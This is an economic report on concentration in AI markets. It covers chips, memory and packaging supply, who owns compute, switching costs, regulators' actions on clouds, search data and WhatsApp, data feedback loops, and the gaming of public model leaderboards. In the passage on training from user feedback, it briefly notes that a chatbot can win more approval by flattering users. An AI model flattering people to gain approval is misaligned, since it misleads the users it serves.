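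Nvidia also depends on a few large customers. According to company disclosures collected by Epoch AI, four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Google and Amazon are among the largest and design competing chips, so Nvidia would risk a great deal by mistreating them, a protection that small buyers lack.

TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, whoever designs them. A developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's still depends on TSMC and on the same three memory makers. Huawei, which makes its chips through a separate supply chain, accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

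Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each chip component the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use. Its figures, combined with Akimitsu's market shares, show that the most concentrated component is not always the scarcest.

| Component | Who supplies it | Share of world supply that the four designers use |
|---|---|---|
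| Advanced logic wafers, which do the calculations | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic to memory | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Nearly all in early 2025, then 80–85% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the largest has about 57% | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |

Makers of phones and computers buy most of the advanced wafers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them. Packaging has few other uses, so AI companies had to wait about a year for TSMC to expand its capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck. All three manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

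Memory scores much lower than packaging on the concentration index. But a chip designer that lost its memory supplier today could hardly buy from the other two suppliers, because they have already promised their output to other customers.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is a share of chips, whereas the 63% that Akimitsu attributes to the three largest cloud companies is a share of cloud revenue, which includes storage and ordinary websites. Neither figure measures the share of AI compute that a developer could rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps much of its capacity for search, advertising and its own models.

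In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chips that a developer rents count as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates what each of the five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main source of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
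| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between AI research and other uses. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, yet its compute grew about 17-fold in two years. A developer can therefore grow fast without owning chips, as long as the owners keep renting to it.

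Competitors also rent to one another. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. This gives Anthropic another supplier, but one that also sells a rival chatbot.

The most important owners outside the big five are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. According to Epoch AI, the largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and there are dozens of other neoclouds. Investments backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Nvidia calls these investments "sovereign AI", but companies appear to own most of the chips.

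The leading developers still use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a large pool for newcomers and for customers who have lost a supplier. Epoch AI warns that these developers' compute use is growing faster than the world total and that they may take a much larger share within a few years. Customers who lose a supplier then might have to outbid a developer such as OpenAI for replacement compute.

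### Where the computers are

Since 2022, about 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter using the same data.

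Most countries have no AI infrastructure. Researchers at Oxford found data centres able to train or run AI in only 33 countries, and computers suited to training advanced models in only 24, according to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian trade press. American companies designed more than 95% of the accelerators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies run many of the largest data centres in other countries.

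China shows how long replacement can take, even for a large country with a chip industry. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Smugglers have filled part of the gap, bringing in an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

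Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to compute equivalent to 4.6 million H100s today and would have 8.8 million in 2027. Foreign clouds provide about 1 million of this now and would provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027, raising their share from about 22% to 32%. China's compute would nearly double, but foreign suppliers could switch off a larger share of it. In November 2026 the American government imposed sweeping restrictions on China's access to overseas data centres, according to *The chip war's next battleground* by the historian Chris Miller.

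A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has, but their share of the world's compute soon shrinks sharply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts recent growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a country with 10% of the world's AI compute that bought nothing more would have about 4% after one year and 1.5% after two, even if every chip still worked. The chips also become less suitable for the most advanced work. For leading chips, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

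A country with far less compute can still develop models that are fairly close to the best. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet the leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a better one. This allows them to catch up with less compute, but only after someone else has built the better model. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers use distillation aggressively.

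### What keeps a customer with its supplier

Programmers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A customer that moves to another company's chips has to adapt this software, test it again and make it run fast enough. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an investment firm, counts how often research papers mention each chip. It finds that start-ups' chips are settling into specialised uses while Nvidia keeps the general market, though mentions in papers are a better guide to researchers' habits than to commercial sales. The largest developers can afford to rewrite their software. Anthropic, for example, planned to buy many of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

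Moving between clouds has other costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $500,000 a month on its cloud and stores 2 million gigabytes there. If the provider charges 5 cents for each gigabyte that leaves, moving the data costs $100,000. The company then runs both clouds for six months while its engineers learn the new system and check that everything works, which costs an extra $3 million. Its old contract then runs for another 18 months, with a minimum payment of $400,000 a month, or $7.2 million. The data charge is about 1% of the total, so abolishing it would hardly affect the company's decision.

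These costs discourage customers from leaving, which gives the provider market power. If the provider closed the account, the company might owe neither the minimum payment nor the data charge. But it might also lose the chance to copy its data, and it would have no old system to rely on during those six months. How vulnerable the company is to coercion depends on the length of that period and on whether it has kept copies of its data elsewhere.

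The new supplier also needs spare machines. Chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power in 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

New cloud companies can't quickly make up the shortfall, because they need electricity as well as chips. Akimitsu notes that the wait to connect a new American power plant is five years, up from under two in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, if a newcomer took 14 months to match today's largest site, the largest site at that point would have four times as much capacity.

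### What regulators have found

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that European competition authorities regard switching costs, and services that work poorly together, as possible sources of lock-in. The most detailed findings come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which completed an investigation into cloud services generally, including AI, in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It blamed data charges, technical barriers and Microsoft's terms for licensing its software for use on rival clouds.

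The low rate of switching, together with the barriers the authority documented, suggests that few providers have to worry about losing an established customer. The low rate doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay. The investigation ended with a recommendation that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it set rules of conduct for each company.

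In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The Data Act, another EU law, as adopted in 2023, bans cloud-switching charges from January 2027. The ban will most help customers with a lot of data and short contracts. The company in the example above would still have to pay $10.2 million of its $10.3 million bill.

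### Cheaper models and new suppliers

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases this on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a multiple-choice exam in doctorate-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

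The estimate assumes that users always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. Pplware's Portuguese summary of the research, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, points out that few real customers do this, so they save less. Some developers may also train their models for the tests. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, though the researchers didn't test this. If that is the reason, the company's market power over that level doesn't last long.

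Much of the competition comes from open-weight models. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary with the test:

- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity, and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.
- The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
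- *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 tests, finds four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The private tests are better evidence, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. A customer's fallback is therefore probably somewhat more than four months behind.

Competition among chip designers is growing too. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The third-quarter shipments exceeded all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The growth in TPU shipments weakens Nvidia's position more than any start-up has, but TSMC's is as strong as before.

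### Why last year's model may not be enough

People disagree about whether falling prices weaken the leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests that customers have little reason to stay loyal to a provider when a better and cheaper service is always a few months away. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) replies that the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper, so open models are less of a threat than they seem.

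How easily a customer can replace its AI provider depends on what the customer needs. A clinic that uses AI to type up doctors' notes needs a level of accuracy that hardly changes from year to year. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, the clinic can download it and no longer depends much on its provider.

A bank's security team needs to keep up with attackers, who may be using the newest models. Suppose that, after costs, the newest model is worth 100 a month to the bank and a model six months older is worth 40. The provider of the newest model could then extract concessions worth up to 60 a month. If the older model costs 2 a month to run, making it free would lower that limit only to 58.

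The bank's worry is realistic. Epoch AI's researchers used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to study security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore do a lot without an account at any leading developer, and a defender who loses access to the best model may not find the remaining flaws before they do.

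A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a capability index, while the best closed model scored 60. If AI progress sped up while the lag stayed the same, the difference would grow.

A customer that has lost its cloud account can download a model but still needs chips to run it. Small models need few chips, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. But a company with millions of users would need a data centre.

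### Shares and times that would favour each view

The thresholds below are rough judgements, because no study has established the exact share at which a supplier becomes dangerous.

| View | Shares that would support it | Replacement times that would support it | Current figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later competition will limit suppliers' power | The largest owners' share falls, and several chip designers each have a substantial share | Large customers can move most of their work within a few months | Five companies own 71% of AI compute, and their share has been rising |
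| Cloud companies can shut out rival developers | Companies that sell competing models control most of the AI compute available to rent | A developer needs longer to move than its money would last | Three companies have 63% of all cloud revenue |
| Suppliers or governments can coerce customers | Suppliers under one government provide 90% or more of an input | The customer needs longer to switch than it can go without | American companies designed over 95% of AI accelerators |
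| A few people could gain lasting power | One developer uses more compute than all its rivals together | Rivals need longer to catch up than the leader needs to seize control | OpenAI used about 28% of the compute of the five leading developers |

The same replacement time can be more serious for some customers than for others. If moving to another cloud takes six months, a developer with enough money for two years can survive a supplier's attempt to force it out of the market, but one with enough for three months would run out before the move was finished. A hospital that depends on the cloud for patient records might not be able to go a day without them.

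The United States government has authority over the designers of nearly all AI chips, and China has not been able to replace their chips after four years of restrictions. This is strong evidence that governments can have coercive power through chips. The evidence that a single cloud company has comparable power is weaker, because a customer with time to prepare can keep a second provider and an open-weight model ready. If a customer has done neither, the provider's power over it depends more on how long switching would take than on the provider's market share.

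## How control of data and of routes to users affects competition

Chips are scarce because factories take years to build, whereas data can be copied at almost no cost. Data therefore gives a company a lasting advantage only if the company can stop others from getting a copy. Routes to users are even easier to close, because the owner of a messaging app can shut out a rival's chatbot by changing the app's terms of service.

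### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Who can exclude whom | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Websites can turn away the programs that copy their pages, but cannot take back old copies | Briefly for old text, which many developers have; longer for new text if sites admit only some developers |
| Licensed archives, such as a newspaper's back issues | The owner can refuse anyone who hasn't paid | As long as the licence is exclusive |
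| Records of how people use a service | The service can refuse everyone else | While people keep using the service, since old records lose value as habits change |
| An organisation's private files | The organisation can refuse everyone, except that a supplier working inside its systems may see them | As long as the files stay secret and up to date |

According to *Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures*, text collected from the web is mostly useful for the first stage of training, before people's preferences and corrections shape the model's answers. A newcomer can download the Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but has no comparable source of preferences and corrections. The largest technology companies have an advantage in collecting these because so many people already search with Google, shop on Amazon and post on Meta's networks.

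### The loop between users and quality

Records of how people use a product could also help a leading company stay ahead. Users' questions and reactions show the company what to improve, and the better product attracts more users. Economists call this a data feedback loop, and people in the industry call it a flywheel.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the loop mathematically. A company's stock of useful data, D, grows with the amount of use, Q, and shrinks as users' questions change. In yearly steps,

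D next year = (1 − μ) × D + η × Q

where η is the amount of useful data that the company gets from each unit of use, and μ is the share of old data that goes stale each year. If use stays constant, the stock settles at ηQ/μ. A newcomer that somehow attracted as many users as the leader would reach a fraction 1 − (1 − μ)ᵗ of the leader's stock after t years. If half of all data went stale each year, it would have 75% of the leader's stock after two years. If only a tenth went stale, it would have 19%.

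In the model, several companies can coexist below a certain threshold, but one company takes the whole market above it. In a simplified version, a company with x times its rival's data attracts xᵏ times as much use, which then gives it xᵏ times as much data. If k is 0.5, a fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in the next round and to 1.4-fold in the one after. If k is 1.5, the same lead grows to eightfold and then to 23-fold. The argument about data feedback is therefore mostly about how much more use a company gets from having more data.

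### What studies of the loop have found

The best measurements of how user data affects quality come from web search, where companies have collected clicks for decades. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* describes an experiment that varied the amount of data a small search engine used while keeping its algorithm fixed. For some types of query, the small engine could already produce results about as good as Google's. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the study, and more data about them improved the small engine's results.

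Simple statistics suggest why rare queries matter so much. Suppose half of the people who type a certain query want the same page. A search engine that has received the query n times can estimate that share with a typical error of 50/√n percentage points. If Google has received a common query 10,000 times, its error is 0.5 points, and a rival with a tenth of the traffic has an error of 1.6 points, a difference no user would notice. If Google has received a rare query ten times, its error is 16 points, while the rival has received it once and has almost no information about what users want. More data brings diminishing returns on each query, but extra traffic keeps helping because people keep typing other rare queries.

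Better results may still not attract many users. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with Americans who used desktop computers. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back, apparently through inattention. The researchers estimate that correcting people's beliefs about Bing and removing the obstacles to choice would add 15 percentage points to its share. Using Microsoft's search logs, they also concluded that giving Bing Google's click and query data might have little effect on market shares.

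The two studies are compatible because they measured different things (the quality of results in one and market share in the other) and because Bing, which already has far more data than a small search engine, has less to gain from additional data. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* concludes that data sharing is necessary but not sufficient for a more competitive search market. *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes forced sharing, cites testimony from the American case against Google that the remaining gap between Bing and Google came from innovation and better algorithms, not from user data.

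There is less evidence about chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict which answers users would mark with a "love" reaction. Its scores closely matched how reactions changed when the developers tested new versions of their chatbot on real users. A developer without users could not have trained this predictor. But it was much harder to predict whether people would keep using the chatbot, which is the link needed for user data to help a developer keep its users. A chatbot can also get more "love" reactions by flattering people.

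Developers can replace some records of customer use with generated data. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how an AI agent that operates a computer through its screen was trained without customers. The developers started with synthetic examples and human annotations, then repeatedly trained the agent on samples it had generated. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a method that generates practice tasks for such agents and collects their successful attempts. On tasks that combined 40 basic actions in three applications, nearly 50% of attempts succeeded, compared with 14.6% when the agent had to restart from the beginning after each failure. With 50 actions in eight applications, the rates were 18.7% and 0%.

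Developers can most easily train AI models without data from users when software can check the result, for example whether a file is in the right folder. No program can reliably check whether a letter of condolence will comfort its recipient. Data from users should therefore protect an established company more in conversation, search and advice than in programming or office tasks.

### Websites against crawlers

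Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website's owner can state in a file called robots.txt what crawlers may do, but a crawler can ignore the file. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, can block a crawler before it reaches the page. About 17% of the sites using Cloudflare refuse the use of their pages for AI training, and fewer than 1% refuse it for search, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026).

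Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a single crawler for both search and AI training. A site that blocks Googlebot to avoid AI training also disappears from Google's search results, whereas it can block the training crawlers of OpenAI or Anthropic without losing search visitors. Cloudflare argues that this gives established search companies an unfair advantage and encourages newcomers to disguise their crawlers. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports Cloudflare's claim that the largest search engine has access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in this complaint.

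In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block these dual-purpose crawlers on sites that had refused AI training. It then softened the plan with a setting that blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but admits the dual-purpose crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft with a request not to train on what they copy. Sites can still block all of them if they are willing to give up search traffic. The compromise spares websites a choice between keeping search traffic and refusing AI training, but it preserves the search companies' advantage, because they still get the pages and only have to promise not to train on them.

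On 30 October an Anthropic employee proposed a single robots.txt line that websites could use to opt out of AI training by all companies. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that the proposal has no official status but could become the standard because these four companies are so large. She notes that it has no matching line for search, although two of its supporters have almost the entire search market. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* quotes a technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers, who accused the companies of using their combined influence to impose a weak standard.

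The line does not stop a crawler from copying a page, and it does not affect text that developers already have, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out. Anthropic has begun to apply it, Microsoft will start in February 2027, and Google aims to start sometime that year. Google also plans to treat the line as a refusal of "grounding" in its Gemini app, so Gemini could not look up the page to support an answer. A site that refuses training might therefore lose visitors from Gemini.

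Such refusals may help established developers. They keep the text they collected when few sites objected, while a newcomer that respects the refusals has to pay for the text or do without it. Cloudflare has a scheme that pays websites when their content appears in a chatbot's answer, but it announced only two partners, Ceramic.AI and You.com.

Publishers also object to AI summaries that appear above the search results and answer the user's question. One study found that the top-ranked site received 58% fewer clicks per search when a summary appeared, according to Sabah's *İngiltere’den yapay zeka özetlerine kıskaç*, a Turkish news report. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withdraw from these summaries without losing their search ranking, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). The authority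 suggested that this would help publishers negotiate payment, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out* (2026).

So far few publishers seem eager to use the new right. Google made the opt-out control available worldwide in August, but a publisher has to leave all of Google's AI search features or none. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out decision*, publishers were waiting for figures on how many readers these features send them, which Google had to supply in Britain by 3 December. If leaving would lose a publisher too many readers, the right will not help it much in negotiations.

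### Sharing Google's search data

A federal judge in Washington found that Google had illegally monopolised online search, and ordered it to give rivals some of its data and search results. Nearly a year after the final order, the judge was "increasingly concerned" by delays in carrying it out (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). In November a committee of technical experts told the judge that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing them from using the results for grounding (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). Since chatbots use search results largely for grounding, this restriction could remove much of the benefit to AI companies.

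Both sides have appealed and asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google argues that it earned its dominance. The government wants to overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). If these payments help Google remain the default search engine, they may matter more than the data, because people often keep whatever default they have, as Allcott and colleagues found.

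A European Union decision of July 2026 requires Google to start sharing anonymised records of queries, clicks and rankings with rivals in January 2027, according to Pala (2026), in *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*. Chatbots with a search function qualify for the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and meet other conditions. They may use the records to improve search and grounding but not to train general models, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* explains. Recipients get daily records for five years at prices based on cost.

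How much the records help will depend on what Google removes to protect users' privacy. Rare queries are the most useful to a small search engine, but they are also more likely to identify the person who typed them. Under the decision, Google will remove some of them. Google wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries but lost that argument, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026).

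### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp and Android

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the app's terms on 15 October 2025 to exclude companies whose main service there was AI. It gave those already on WhatsApp three months to leave, so people could talk to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and several smaller chatbots there only until mid-January 2026. Meta had previously given some of these chatbots' developers technical help. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app with an icon that users could not remove, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. A shop could still use a rival's model to answer its customers on WhatsApp.

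Competition authorities acted before finishing their investigations. Turkey's authority ordered Meta to readmit rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp on workable terms. In the EU, Meta offered access for a fee that the European Commission considered too high for competitors to survive. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

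This is a clear example of foreclosure, since Meta controlled the route to users, had a competing product and shut its rivals out. The extent of the harm is less certain. Meta argued that chatbots didn't need WhatsApp and that they strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument that chatbots don't need WhatsApp is stronger for ChatGPT, which many people open directly, than for a small newcomer with no audience of its own.

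A rival assistant may be easy to install on an Android phone, but it is less useful than Google's Gemini if it can't respond to a spoken command or work inside other apps. A second EU decision of July 2026 requires Google to give rival assistants these abilities, so that someone could ask one to book a taxi, for example. Users should get these features from July 2027, by which time many may be used to Gemini.

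### What a supplier learns inside a customer's systems

A company reveals far more about itself by connecting an AI agent to its email, files and accounts than by occasionally asking a chatbot a question. If an insurer uses an agent to assess claims, for example, the agent's supplier may receive the claims, the insurer's rules for paying them and the corrections that experienced staff make to the agent's decisions. The corrections are especially valuable because they are ready-made training examples. The supplier could use them to build its own claims service, or to improve a model it also sells to the insurer's competitors. Marciniak notes that companies active in several layers of AI can use such data to improve their later products.

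Contracts can restrict what an AI supplier learns from a customer such as an insurer, but each restriction has limits. A ban on training keeps the insurer's methods out of the supplier's next model, but does not by itself stop the supplier's staff from reading stored requests when they investigate a fault, or from noticing that the insurer's use has doubled. A limit on retention reduces the amount of material in storage, and therefore what a hacker or a court could obtain. If the insurer's AI agent handles 5,000 claims a day, a supplier that deletes records after 30 days holds about 150,000 claims at any time, while one that deletes them after a day holds 5,000. However, deleting a record does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

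Customers have trouble checking whether a supplier keeps its promises, and small customers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Data protection law helps only partly. If the customer is an insurer, for example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects the people who make claims but not the insurer's method of pricing its policies. Contracts may also permit things that a customer would expect them to forbid. The FTC's study of cloud partnerships found that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

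An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends the supplier nothing. If it prefers a supplier's model, it can at least keep its own copy of the corrections. It could then use them to prepare another model, which would let it switch faster and weaken any threat by the supplier to cut it off.

### Bargaining over data together

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that people who produce information negotiate as groups. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and producers who sell separately have little reason to create more. Journalists, researchers, artists or ordinary users would entrust their data to an organisation that would negotiate on their behalf for payment, limits on how developers use the data, and reports on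 that use.

In an invented example, a developer would earn an extra $500 million a year if its chatbot covered the news well, which requires articles from any 60 of 100 publishers. A single publisher has no bargaining power, because the developer can do without its articles. If 41 publishers refuse together, the developer loses the whole $500 million, so they can demand a large part of it. A group of 30 would get nothing, which makes the first publishers reluctant to join. Publishers outside the group can also sell to the developer while the members hold out.

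The main legal obstacle to collective bargaining over data is that competition law generally forbids competitors to fix prices together. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that bargaining groups are lawful, though they acknowledge that a very strong group could behave like a cartel. They also want better ways of estimating what data is worth to a model, and an end to unauthorised copying. Bargaining power should be greatest over new reporting, specialist knowledge and private records, and weakest over old text, which developers already have, and data that models can generate themselves.

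Licence fees could also make the AI market more concentrated. A flat fee, like the cost of a compulsory safety audit, is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. In the earlier example of a market with 300 million subscribers and room for three developers, a licence fee of $3 billion a year per developer would leave room for only two. An exclusive licence would be worse, because the richest developer could pay to keep the data from everyone else.

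Vincent and colleagues argue that free data favours the rich too, because the companies with the most capital can do the most with it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that fees would favour those companies less. The terms of the licence matter more. A fee set as a share of revenue would be easier on small developers than a flat fee. Vincent and colleagues also suggest licences that leave data open to everyone except the market leaders, which would help newcomers directly. But a group seeking the most money may prefer to sell exclusive rights to the highest bidder, so regulators could require non-exclusive licences as a condition of letting competing sellers bargain together.

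## What public model rankings do not show

Public model rankings order released models by test scores or users' votes. Buyers use them to choose a model, and politicians and journalists use them to judge which company or country is ahead. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched the best American models and beat them on at least one test. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race by burdening its own developers with rules, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But Kimi K3's scores do not measure the American lead in computing power for training, which the Institute for Progress puts at about sixteenfold.

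### How a ranking works

Some rankings use a model's average score across several tests. Every model gets the same questions, and its score on each test is the share it answers correctly. The average can hide a model's score in the subject that matters most to a buyer. A model that scores 95% in programming and 65% in law has the same average as one that scores 80% in both, but a law firm should choose the second because it scores higher in law.

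Other rankings use votes. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports and online games. If model A has a score of R₁ and model B a score of R₂, the chance that a visitor prefers A's answer is

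P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against a model with an equal score, 51% with a lead of 10 points, and 64% with a lead of 100 points. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method infers that A would beat C. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

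Such a ranking can help a shop choose a chatbot for its customers. Customers would hardly notice a 10-point difference, so the shop might as well take the cheaper model. The ranking is less useful for choosing a model to do long or risky jobs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that votes measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, not how well a model performs in sustained work with serious consequences.

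### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena treated different developers. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected their own sample of comparisons in early 2025 to find out who was testing unnamed models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena ranking, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. No university lab tested any privately.

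Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model raises a developer's score even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on which visitors happen to vote. Suppose luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction. The higher score of two identical models will then be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20. Visitors would hardly notice a 20-point difference, but it can move a model up several places.

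Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These results are better evidence than the paper's simulation, which leaves the size of the gain unclear. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing twenty.

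Large companies also got more data from the site. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, whereas no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

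Training on Arena data can help a developer do well in the ranking without improving its model much in other ways. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

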